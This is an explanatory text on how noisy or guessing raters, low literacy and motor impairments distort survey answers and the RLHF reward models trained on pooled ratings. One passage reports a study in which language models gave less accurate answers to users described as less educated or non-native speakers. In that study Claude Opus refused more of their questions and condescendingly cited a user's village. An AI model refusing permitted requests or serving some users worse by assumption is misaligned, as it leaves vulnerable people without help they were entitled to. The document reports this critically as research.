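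The 2013 working paper by Andersson and colleagues reports that Statistics Denmark invited a random sample of adults aged 18 to 80, and about 11% responded. The first experiment had 2,334 participants, of whom 1,396 returned for the second a year later. The cognitive test had 20 puzzles in which people picked the symbol that completed a pattern. The main analysis left out anyone who chose the same column in every row.

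| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Row where someone indifferent to risk would switch | 3 | 6 |
| People in the main analysis | 1,756 | 1,142 |
| Correlation between test score and number of safe choices | −0.073 | +0.114 |
| The same correlation among the 905 people analysed on both lists | −0.120 | +0.084 |

Low scorers seemed more averse to risk on the first list and less averse on the second, and both correlations were statistically significant. A real difference in risk aversion should have the same direction on both lists, so guessing is the better explanation. However, test scores explained only 0.5% of the variation in safe choices on the first list and 1.3% on the second.

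Andersson and colleagues then fitted a model in which people could differ both in their taste for risk and in how noisily they chose:

P(safer lottery) = Φ(ΔU / (τμ))

ΔU is how much better the safer lottery is by the person's own standard, and μ adjusts for the range of prizes in that row. Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. Raising the noise level, τ, brings choices closer to a coin toss, which is the opposite of the effect of raising β.

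When the model assumed the same noise level for everybody, people with low test scores appeared slightly more risk-averse, but the difference was only marginally significant. When the noise level could vary between people, test scores were no longer significantly linked to risk aversion, but low scorers chose more noisily. The most educated participants chose less noisily, even when the model controlled for test scores.

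Modelling noise can reveal differences between groups as well as remove them. Older people also chose more noisily, and they turned out to be slightly less averse to risk than younger people only after the model allowed for this noise.

Later research mostly supports this account. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) combined 62 results from 30 studies and found no credible link between cognitive ability and risk aversion. *Cognitive abilities and risk-taking* reaches the same conclusion with different measures. In a follow-up, *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2020) recommend combining balanced lists with a model of who answers noisily. *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* mentions several studies in which the link appeared only when the gambles were hypothetical,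 as are questions about a robot that someone has never used.

The test scores don't measure literacy, because the puzzles used symbols and a fluent reader can do badly at them. The researchers also recruited people by letter and ran the experiment online, so few people who could barely read are likely to have taken part. Schooling is a closer but still rough proxy for literacy. On the first list, people with at least four years of higher education made, on average, nearly half a safe choice fewer than those with only basic schooling. On the second list, the more educated groups made more safe choices, although the difference was not significant for every group. These results don't measure how people with limited literacy answer, but the mechanism requires only a lopsided form and some people who guess more than others.

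### Consistent answers can still be wrong

A designer could try to detect guessing by looking for contradictions. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, did this with a large sample of Dutch households. In the 2013 version of the paper, 1,182 adults each made 25 decisions about dividing points between two accounts. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each time, so putting a point in one account might mean giving up two in the other. The computer then paid out one account, chosen at random.

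Someone contradicts themselves if they choose division A when they could have had B, then choose B when they could have had A with points to spare. The researchers scored each person's consistency from 0 to 1, based on how much the available budgets would have to shrink to remove every contradiction. Younger people and those with more education or higher incomes were more consistent. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth, even when compared with people of similar income and education.

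Choi and colleagues point out that people may cope with a hard problem by adopting a simple rule, which makes their choices consistent without revealing what they want. Someone who didn't understand the screen and put every point in the same account would get a perfect consistency score. Someone who always said yes would also get one if the test only checked whether they gave the same answer twice. A system that gives consistent raters more weight would give both of them the most weight.

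### Agreeing, skipping and rating

People with little education are more likely to agree with a statement regardless of its content, according to earlier research cited in *Clusters of cultures*. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* reports the same tendency among older, poorer and less-educated people in the United States, and warns that researchers can mistake answering habits for real differences between groups.

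Suppose Tomas is comfortable with half of the robot's passes. He automatically says yes to 30% of questions and answers the rest truthfully. If the robot asks "Did I leave enough room?", he says yes 65% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). If it asks "Was that too close?", he also says yes 65% of the time, which suggests that he is comfortable with only 35% of passes. Asking each question half the time and averaging the two estimates gives the correct figure of 50%.

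Reversing a question by adding "not" can cause new errors. *Collecting quantitative experimental data from a non-WEIRD population* reports that statements containing a negation were the most confusing for participants in rural Sierra Leone, many of whom couldn't read. A pairwise comparison avoids this problem because it has no statement to agree with, although someone may still favour the first option.

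In *Yes, no, maybe so*, Scott, Gharai and colleagues (2019) show that a person's answer can differ greatly from what they mean. They asked 21 rural women in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh survey questions about their care in pregnancy or childbirth, then asked what each question had meant to them. Two of the women, for example, gave answers that an ordinary survey would have recorded as good care. One said staff had asked permission before examining her, but when the interviewer asked how, she explained that they hadn't. The other said staff had introduced themselves, although she didn't know the word for "introduction" and nobody had done so.

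Rating scales were even less successful. The researchers tried 14 versions, some with numbers, colours, stars or faces, and none of the first 12 women could make sense of degrees of agreement. Limited schooling may not be the only reason, since the full sample included four women with at least 12 years of education. Massey (2025), in *Survey Practice in Non-Survey-Literate Populations*, uses "survey literacy" for a separate skill, which includes knowing what a respondent is supposed to do. Some of the women in Madhya Pradesh seemed anxious, as though they were failing a test.

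Explanations can reveal errors in people's ratings. In rural Nepal, people often gave a clear reason for their view but then chose "agree" when they meant "disagree", or the reverse, according to *Validating an Agency-based Tool for Measuring Women's Empowerment*. One respondent strongly disagreed that she avoided working outside the home because it would get her into trouble, but explained that her parents would scold her if she worked outside it. A system that stored only her rating would learn the opposite of what she meant, but one that also kept her explanation could detect the contradiction.

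Sometimes a person understands the question, but their answer reflects a lack of alternatives. Several women told Scott and colleagues that they would return to the same clinic because they couldn't afford another. A company that counted return visits as satisfaction would make the choice-set error described earlier. Another woman had no preference about her position during delivery because she was giving birth for the first time and hadn't known what to expect. Someone who doesn't know what a robot can do may also express no preference until they see the options.

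Blank answers are hard to interpret. *Measuring health literacy among low literate people* tested two questionnaires on 13 people. The seven who received the standard version left 17 answers blank, and the six who received a simplified one left ten. Those numbers are too small to show that simplifying helped. Among about 360,000 people in a British health study, 67% chose "I don't know" at least once, and *Patterns of item nonresponse behaviour to survey questionnaires are systematic* concludes that such answers aren't random. Filling the gaps with the average of other people's answers could therefore introduce bias.

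A blank answer doesn't reliably indicate poor reading. In *Community perspectives on epigenetic dementia risk testing*, skipping optional questions was unrelated to education and much more common among people with high health literacy, possibly because they knew they could skip. Skipped questions can also make it harder to identify the people a designer is looking for. In one English survey, 9% of participants skipped the question about their qualifications. *The effect of survey method on survey participation* suggests that people with no qualifications may have missed the option for them because it came last.

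### What pictures, shorter scales and speech change

Answer scales can use pictures instead of words, but people may interpret the pictures in unintended ways. When Scott and colleagues asked whether staff had done everything they could to control pain, one woman pointed to the saddest face. She chose it because her own face had looked like that when she was in pain, even though the staff had been kind and supportive. In Sierra Leone, a picture of a staircase improved answers in a pretest, but in the main study many people still pointed only to the top or bottom step, or said something that contradicted the step they chose.

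Shorter scales are easier to understand, but they record less about how strongly someone feels. In *Patient readiness for shared decision making about treatment*, seven people with low literacy tested a five-point scale. Some couldn't tell "for a large part" from "almost completely", and they recommended three points. The researchers kept at least four points because they considered four the minimum for a reliable questionnaire.

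Offering only two options also has drawbacks. Women in Madhya Pradesh tended to say yes when Scott and colleagues asked whether the washrooms were clean. They seemed more willing to mention a problem when they could choose "somewhat clean/somewhat dirty". A robot might get better answers by asking whether it was "too close, a bit close or fine" than by asking for a yes or no, or a score out of ten.

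People with limited literacy can answer questions that an interviewer reads aloud, but the interviewer can change both the question and the answer. Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges with interviewer administration of EQ-5D questionnaires in a large-scale population survey*, analysed 46 recordings from a health survey in the Chinese city of Nanjing. Interviewers reworded questions in 74% of the recordings and skipped some in 59%. In 30%, they chose an answer based on their own interpretation of what the person had said. One respondent described their anxiety as "more than moderate", and the interviewer recorded it as moderate.

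Difficulty understanding the questions was one reason for these changes. The survey was also long, and some interviewers thought they could judge a person's health by looking. These shortcuts may help explain why so many people in Chinese surveys appear to have no health problems. The interviewers probably meant to help, but their errors tended to match what they expected to hear, as a carer's do when answering for someone else.

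People may also be more likely to agree when they answer by telephone. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* reports that some surveys found more agreement by telephone than face to face, but an earlier review found no difference.

### Voice assistants for people who read little

An automated voice can at least ask everyone the same question. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) compared six ways of asking 315 women in rural India ten questions, some about money, periods and contraception. Of the women, 38% had no formal schooling and 44% had only primary education.

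| How the survey asked | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| Paper form, read aloud by a local volunteer | 46% |
| Web form with optional audio | 51% |
| Voice on a web page, with answers by tapping | 68% |
| Automated phone call | 74% |
| Phone call with a slower, more respectful AI voice | 83% |
| The same, with local dialect and sounds such as "hmm" | 89% |

The women who had a volunteer read them the paper questions answered the fewest, even though they didn't have to read. So not having to read can't fully explain the improvement. Some women may have found it easier to discuss contraception with a machine than with someone local, although they didn't know the voice was an AI.

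Each volunteer used only one method with 15 women, and Maurya did not assign the methods at random. The results in the last two rows of the table didn't differ significantly, so there is little evidence that the "hmm" helped. The study measured whether women answered, but not whether their answers were true. A polite, patient voice might produce more honest answers or just more agreement, and Maurya acknowledges both possibilities.

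Speech recognition adds another source of error. *FormBharo* (2026) describes a voice agent that enrols low-income mothers in rural Maharashtra in a health programme. Callers hesitate and correct themselves halfway through an answer, and one wrongly recorded answer can lead the agent to ask the wrong questions for the rest of the call. If an agent records each answer correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every answer on a ten-question form right only about 60% of the time.

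Reading each answer back would catch some errors, but "You said two children, is that right?" invites a caller like Tomas to agree. Asking "Was that two or three?" is safer. Speech recognition also has to suit the way people speak. For Indian schools, *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (2026) recommends systems that can handle regional names and sentences mixing Hindi with English. If a system often mishears such sentences, it will treat clear speakers as unreliable.

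### Ratings that train an assistant

Developers who use ratings to decide which answers an assistant should give also face Grace's problem. If some users give a random number of stars, from one to five, 40% of the time, an assistant that deserves five stars averages 4.2 from them, and one that deserves one star averages 1.8. These users will seem harder to please than they are if the assistant is good, and easier to please if it is bad. Any improvement will also seem to matter 40% less to them than it does.

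In *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), people rated a chatbot that screens for depression, and their ratings did not differ significantly by education. A third of them had asked the chatbot to explain a question or its scoring, and most of those found the explanation helpful. But similar ratings don't prove that everyone's experience was equally good, since a habit of agreeing can raise a score while guessing lowers it. The researchers asked participants for ratings, whereas users of an ordinary app decide whether to leave one. None of the studies cited here shows how that decision varies with literacy.

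Assistants may also give some people worse answers to rate. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, each with a short description of the person asking. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the description suggested little education or a non-native speaker of English. On science questions, the drop was smaller and not always significant.

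Claude Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less-educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. In one refusal, it called the terminology "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The model acted on an assumption about a group instead of the person's request, as an interpreter does when it guesses Helen's wishes from her diagnosis.

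The users in this test were invented, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may have exaggerated the effect. The models are also several generations old, so the figures don't describe current assistants.

The researchers suggest that human ratings may be part of the cause. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, which would teach a model to repeat those beliefs. The study didn't test this, but an example shows how it could happen. Suppose expert raters prefer a correct answer to a popular misconception 80% of the time, and other raters do so 40% of the time. A reward model trained on equal numbers of ratings from each group will favour the correct answer, which gets 60% of the votes. If the developer instead trains a separate model for each group, the second group will get the misconception, because their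 mistake is treated as a preference even though they wanted the correct answer.

None of the studies cited here tested reward learning on raters with low literacy. Researchers could test this directly by assigning preferences, as Ghosal and colleagues did. They could tell people with different reading levels what to prefer, check that they had understood, and collect their choices both in writing and by voice, with the options balanced as in the two Danish lists. If the preferences learned from speech were accurate but those learned from the written form were wrong, reading would be the likely cause, and a designer would know to change the form before drawing conclusions about the people who filled it in.

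## Pooling many raters when some are noisier than others

Developers of language models usually train a single reward model on judgements from thousands of raters. Each rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the answer they think is better. The reward model, a neural network that scores each answer, is trained to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the noisy-rational model with a β of 1. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for changing too much from how it wrote before.

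This procedure assumes that one reward function can represent everyone's preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) calls this the preference homogeneity assumption. The procedure also usually ignores who gave which answer, so it can't distinguish a rater who wants something unusual from one who pressed the wrong button.

### Typists and switch users

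Suppose a developer asks raters whether an assistant should give short answers or full ones. Fast typists want short answers because they can ask for more in seconds, while people who type with a switch want full answers because a follow-up question takes them minutes. Each group values its preferred answer 1 unit more than the other answer. The typists have a β of 3, and the switch users have a β of 0.5 because their switches often select the wrong option.

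| | β | Pick the short answer | Pick the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typists | 3 | 95% | 5% |
| Switch users | 0.5 | 38% | 62% |

If the groups are the same size, the short answer gets 67% of the votes, and the reward model scores it 0.69 higher than the full one. If both groups had a β of 3, the vote would be a tie. To find how large the noisier group must be to prevail, let f be its share of the raters:

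0.953 × (1 − f) + 0.378 × f = 0.5

The solution is 0.79, so switch users must make up more than 79% of the raters before the full answer wins.

Training the language model then magnifies the majority's preference. In the standard objective that Shirali and colleagues describe, a reward difference of d multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by exp(d / k), where k is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If raters favor short answers two to one, the reward difference is about 0.69, which multiplies the odds of a short answer by more than 900 when k is 0.1. The resulting assistant would almost always give short answers.

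Noise matters much less when the noisier group is small. If switch users are 5% of the raters, the short answer gets 92% of the votes. It would still get 91% if switch users misfired no more often than the typists, so they are outvoted because there are few of them.

Pooling also hides how strongly people care. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equal groups. One strongly wants long summaries, one strongly wants short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries both have a higher average reward than medium ones, but the pooled method ranks medium first. It ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives in the dataset, so an answer that nobody strongly prefers can rank first because few people rank it last.

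The result therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included. In another example, raising one answer's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% changed which of the other two came out ahead. Halving everyone's β could also change the winner, although nobody's wishes had changed. Collecting more anonymous comparisons doesn't help, because no method can learn the average reward from them. But knowing just that two comparisons came from the same person allows a better approximation.

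### Estimating each rater's reliability

A developer who records which rater gave each answer can estimate reliability and reward together. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give every rater s a separate coefficient:

P(s picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_s(r_A − r_B)))

They let β_s run from −1 to 1. As before, 0 means random answers, but a negative β means that the rater tends to pick the option with the lower reward. (Since the data reveal only the product of β and the reward difference, the method also has to fix the scale of the rewards.)

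The algorithm starts with a guess and then alternates between updating the raters and updating the rewards. Its update for a rater is

β_s = Σ d_i / (2 Σ κ_i d_i²)

where d_i is the current score of the option the rater chose in comparison i, minus the score of the one they rejected. κ_i is a positive number that the algorithm recalculates in each round. The sign of β_s therefore depends on whether the options a rater chose have higher scores in total than the ones they rejected. When the algorithm updates the rewards, it gives raters with a β near zero little influence and reverses the votes of those with a negative β.

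Shejole and colleagues tested this on 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 crowdworkers judged which of two faces was older. The method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for a model that treated all workers alike. The gain may be small partly because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy comparisons. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.04% to 69.59%.

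The benefit was much clearer when the researchers added artificial spammers to the face data. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. As spammers rose to 44% of all workers, the new method and two similar ones held up best, while the model that treated all workers alike got much worse.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to train simulated robots. Its method learns a trust value for each expert, which can be positive, near zero or negative. In one task, four simulated experts compared a robot arm's attempts to sweep an object into a hole, and one of them always leaned towards the worse attempt. With this method, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time. Two methods that ignored the experts' identities stayed near zero, and a third reached about half the new method's rate.

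An adversarial expert, who reliably gives the wrong answer, can be more useful than one who answers at random. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, the robot scored 533 with two reliable experts, two random ones and one adversary. It scored 263 when a third random expert replaced the adversary. This is because the method could reverse the adversary's votes but learn nothing from random ones.

Developers can apply reliability weighting to language models too. Hosseini and colleagues list several methods for this, including one that estimates both how reliable each rater is and whether each label is correct.

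### When disagreement looks like sabotage

Reversing votes makes sense if there is a right answer. For example, a face has an actual age, and the simulated experts all judged robots against the same hidden reward. With real preferences, a rater who keeps choosing the "wrong" option may want something different.

In the example of short and full answers, a method with signed trust can explain all the votes with one shared reward. It gives the short answer a lead of 3 units, and it gives typists a trust of 1 and switch users a trust of −0.17. These values exactly predict the 95% and 38% in the table. But each vote a switch user casts for the full answer counts as evidence for the short one. The pooled model at least gave the short answer a smaller lead, of 0.69.

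The opposite explanation, in which the full answer is 3 units better, the switch users are slightly reliable and the typists are strongly adversarial, fits equally well. Hosseini and colleagues prove that more data cannot remove this ambiguity. Their method chooses between the explanations by starting with equal trust in everyone and no difference between the options, so the first update follows the pooled vote. In tests with ten simulated experts, it found the correct reward about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversaries. When adversaries were the majority, it reversed the reliable experts' preferences instead.

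Those reliable and adversarial experts were equally consistent, so the larger group won. When one group is noisier, the first update depends on the votes rather than the number of people in each group, and the noisier group again needs more than 79% of the raters to win. Switch users could therefore make up three quarters of the raters and still have their votes reversed.

This hazard is an inference from the formulas. Neither study examined disabled raters, or groups that sincerely wanted different things. Complete reversal also requires the groups to disagree about most of what the developer asks. Suppose there are ten questions, each with a difference of 1 unit, and the typists are numerous enough to determine the shared reward. The fitted β for the switch users then depends on how often the groups agree:

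| Questions on which the groups agree | Fitted β for switch users (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.1 |

If the groups agree on eight questions and disagree on the other two, the method counts the disagreements as further evidence that the switch users are unreliable and gives all their answers less weight. This seems more likely than reversal, since most people want answers that are correct and easy to follow. Hosseini and colleagues saw something similar with a simulated expert who was adversarial only some of the time. Their method gave that expert's votes less weight instead of reversing them.

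Raters who give few answers may also get a negative fitted β by chance, even if they agree with everyone else. Suppose a switch user with a β of 0.5 answers five questions, each comparing options that differ by 1 unit. There is a 28% chance that most of the answers will favour the worse option, which would make the fitted β negative. For a typist, the chance is 0.1%. A prior that favours positive values would reduce this risk, as would waiting for more answers before reversing anyone's votes.

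Developers could also forbid negative values of β, as some related methods do. This would prevent reversal, but a group that usually disagreed with the majority would get a β of 0, and the system would ignore its answers. A better safeguard is to measure reliability on questions where everyone should agree, such as which of two answers gets a simple sum right. A switch user who does fairly well on those questions but often disagrees with the majority on others probably has different preferences and isn't sabotaging the results.

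### Answers that may not be preferences

Some inconsistent answers may not express any preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine ratings. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a language model on raters' judgements.) The paper draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, perhaps to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. When researchers asked the same people the same political questions months later, many gave essentially unrelated answers.

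Similar behaviour appears in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One person saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical content scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no real preference, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. Four seemed to be measurement problems, such as a misread task, and one a genuine but unsettled view.

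They recommend that developers exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, word questions better when people form their preferences while answering, and fix the task when the measurement is at fault. They reserve methods that represent several points of view for genuine disagreement. They argue that a richer model of noise can't replace these distinctions, because some answers contain no information about values.

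Removing inconsistent raters can change the result. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't just random error, because inconsistent raters tend to judge prompts more permissively.

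The gap may come from random answers rather than more permissive views among inconsistent raters. Someone who would rate a set of prompts at 80 on average, but places the slider at random 44% of the time, will average about 67. The same effect made Grace's guesses on a form look like a preference. Looking at mild prompts separately would test this explanation. If it is right, inconsistent raters should rate those prompts as more harmful than other people do.

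A slip of the hand can also look like a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all inconsistent ratings of generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but someone with a tremor who uses a slider could also rate the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. Letting people type the number or confirm it before moving on would help distinguish slips from non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits they measured barely predicted which raters were inconsistent, so developers can't use those traits to screen people out. That finding comes from one dataset, however, and in the Dutch experiment on dividing points, people with more education were more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model.

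### How raters drop out or get excluded

Developers can exclude raters before training starts. A common method is the attention check, an item that tells the rater which option to select. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put three checks in each set of 30 posts and discarded a person's answers if they failed two. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a stricter qualifying test, which required at least 80% accuracy on attention checks and excluded one candidate who got two out of three right.

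Suppose someone reads every instruction but selects the wrong option 20% of the time and can't correct it. With three checks, the strict rule has a 49% chance of excluding them, against 6% for someone who slips 2% of the time. Excluding only people who fail at least two of the three checks lowers those chances to 10% and 0.1%. Both rules are meant to exclude people who aren't reading, but they also exclude some people whose device misfires.

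*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* excluded another candidate who had passed the attention checks but rarely agreed with the others about whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. This person may have misunderstood the task or had a different view of what counts as negative, and agreement with other raters can't show which.

Measures against cheating could cause similar problems. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, the researchers flagged people who selected and copied text, in case they were pasting it into a chatbot, and discarded the flagged answers. That rule could also exclude answers from people who read with difficulty and copy a post into a program that reads it aloud.

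A badly built form can exclude other people before they reach a check. For *The Crowd Work Accessibility Problem* (2017), Swaminathan, Hara and Bigham ran an automatic accessibility checker on 100 survey tasks from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Only two met the most basic level of the web accessibility guidelines. Fifty-six had problems that could affect people with motor impairments, mainly forms without a submit button, which people who rely on a keyboard may be unable to send. The researchers also inspected 12 transcription tasks by hand and found that five required a mouse. These figures are old and cover only one website.

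Time limits are another barrier. *Investigating the accessibility of crowdwork tasks on Mechanical Turk* (2021), which began with a survey of 1,000 workers, found that completion times and the way tasks are presented often don't suit disabled people. For *Accessible Crowdwork?* (2015), Zyskowski, Morris and colleagues interviewed 17 disabled workers and job coaches and surveyed 631 disabled adults. They found that the design of the work could unintentionally exclude people and might damage their reputation on the platform. If a platform uses reputation to decide who may do a task, one inaccessible job could keep someone from getting others.

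Even so, many disabled people do this work. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *Understanding the Microtask Crowdsourcing Experience for Workers with Disabilities*, surveyed Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and kept 1,097 responses. Of these, 181 came from people who reported a disability, including 58 with a condition affecting their arms or hands. Disabled workers found the platform harder to use and had trouble finishing tasks on time, but some said the work gave them a sense of purpose. The survey couldn't reach people who had found the site impossible to use.

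None of these studies measured how often attention checks or time limits remove disabled raters from the data used to train reward models. A platform could measure this by asking raters about disability and comparing exclusion rates. It could then check whether the people it excluded did better with more time or a different input method.

Some projects deliberately recruit disabled people as raters. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, used four expert raters whose experience included mobility impairments and low vision, and it limited sessions to 60 to 90 minutes. According to *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026), disabled people still typically supply the data while crowdworkers who may know little about their community label it. The paper describes guidelines for labelling stuttered speech that researchers designed with people who stutter.

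### Correcting how each rater uses a scale

Raters who agree about an answer may still give it different scores. One person rarely goes above 70, for instance, while another starts at 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by converting the reward model's score, r, into a prediction of each person's rating:

rating = a × r + b

Here b is the person's usual starting point, and a is how far they stretch or compress the scale. With only a few ratings, these estimates would be unreliable, so the method mixes each one with the average for all raters. The weight on the person's own estimate is

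ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much people really differ from each other and V is the uncertainty in this person's estimate. V falls as someone gives more ratings. If ten ratings make V equal to τ², the person's own estimate gets a weight of 50%. Five ratings would give it 33%, and fifty would give it 83%.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset. The typical error in predicting a person's ratings fell by 8.58%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. Most of the improvement came from correcting the starting point. The method began to help once a person had given about five ratings, but with three ratings it did worse than using the average for everyone.

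Correcting the scale can't reveal that someone prefers a different answer. Stretching and shifting scores leaves their order unchanged, so the model picked the preferred answer in 68.3% of pairs both with and without the correction. Switch users who wanted full answers would still get short ones. (Raj did improve accuracy by relabelling the training comparisons with corrected scores and then training a new language model, which goes beyond a change of scale.)

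The correction made predictions worse for 28.1% of people. It pulls estimates for people with the fewest ratings most strongly towards the average, and Raj warns that this could disadvantage under-represented groups if their members tend to give fewer ratings. The formula also uses the same noise level for everyone when it calculates V, so the method will underestimate the uncertainty in its estimates for people whose devices make their ratings unusually erratic.

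### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

If a developer trained a separate reward model for switch users, those users would no longer have to outvote anyone, and noise would only slow the learning. The developer would need about 43 answers from switch users to be 95% sure of identifying the group's preference for full answers by majority vote. A single answer from a typist is just as informative about what typists want.

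But the developer would have to know who belongs to the group, and some people may not want to disclose a disability. People who use the same device can also want different things. In Raj's analysis, age, region, education and other background traits explained almost none of the variation in how people used the rating scale, so a group average can be a poor guide to an individual.

Individual reward models avoid this problem, but Shirali and colleagues note that training and storing them takes a lot of resources. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a system that needs fewer. It learns a small set of shared reward functions from many people, then represents each person as a weighted mixture of them. Adding someone new requires estimating only their weights, and earlier work that Freedman cites found that ten comparisons could be enough.

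The individual models then act as a jury. The language model writes several candidate answers, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The developer can inspect the vote and choose jurors so that every sufficiently large group is represented. In Freedman's demonstration, which used simulated people from different centuries, both the choice of jurors and the voting rule could change the result.

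A jury reduces the penalty for noise because each juror's model casts one whole vote, even if the person's answers were erratic. Suppose every typist and switch user answers ten questions comparing short and full answers, and each person's model votes for whichever kind they chose more often, with ties decided at random. About 78% of the switch users' models will vote for the full answer, compared with 62% of their original votes. Switch users now need to make up 64% of the jury to win, down from 79%. More answers per person would bring that share closer to 50%, but collecting them takes effort.

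The shared reward functions can also limit what a juror can express. If the people who supplied the original data all typed quickly, the system may never have learned a function that accounts for the effort of answering a follow-up question. A switch user who joined later could then answer hundreds of questions and still not have their preferences represented by the model.

Modelling raters separately doesn't always improve predictions. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained systems to classify posts as hateful, offensive or normal. On posts where raters disagreed, a system trained on majority labels was right 57.9% of the time, compared with 54.5% for one with a separate output for each rater. The system with separate outputs was less confident when it was wrong, which could help a moderator decide what to check.

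Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that their system averaged the outputs before giving its answer, which may have erased minority views again. The system had separate outputs for only the 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 posts. A cutoff like this avoids building unreliable models of raters with little data, but it leaves out people who tire quickly.

### Giving noisy groups more weight

A developer who has to use one pooled model can change how much each vote counts. The right weights depend on the purpose. Noisy votes should count for less when raters are estimating a fact, such as someone's age, but equal representation can require them to count for more when raters are expressing what they want. For example, equal numbers of typists and switch users would tie only if each switch user's vote counted 3.7 times as much as a typist's.

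Large weights magnify chance variation, since a few misfires can shift the result, and they would also give more influence to people who click at random to get paid. A more cautious option is to estimate reliability as usual but set a minimum weight of, say, half the average. That would rule out reversal and keep a noisy group's votes in the count, though spammers would keep some influence too.

Choosing weights also requires a good estimate of each group's β. Suppose the developer uses the weight of 3.7, but the switch users' β is really 1 because many of them now have better switches. The switch users would then prevail with only 35% of the raters, and the typists' wishes would count for too little.
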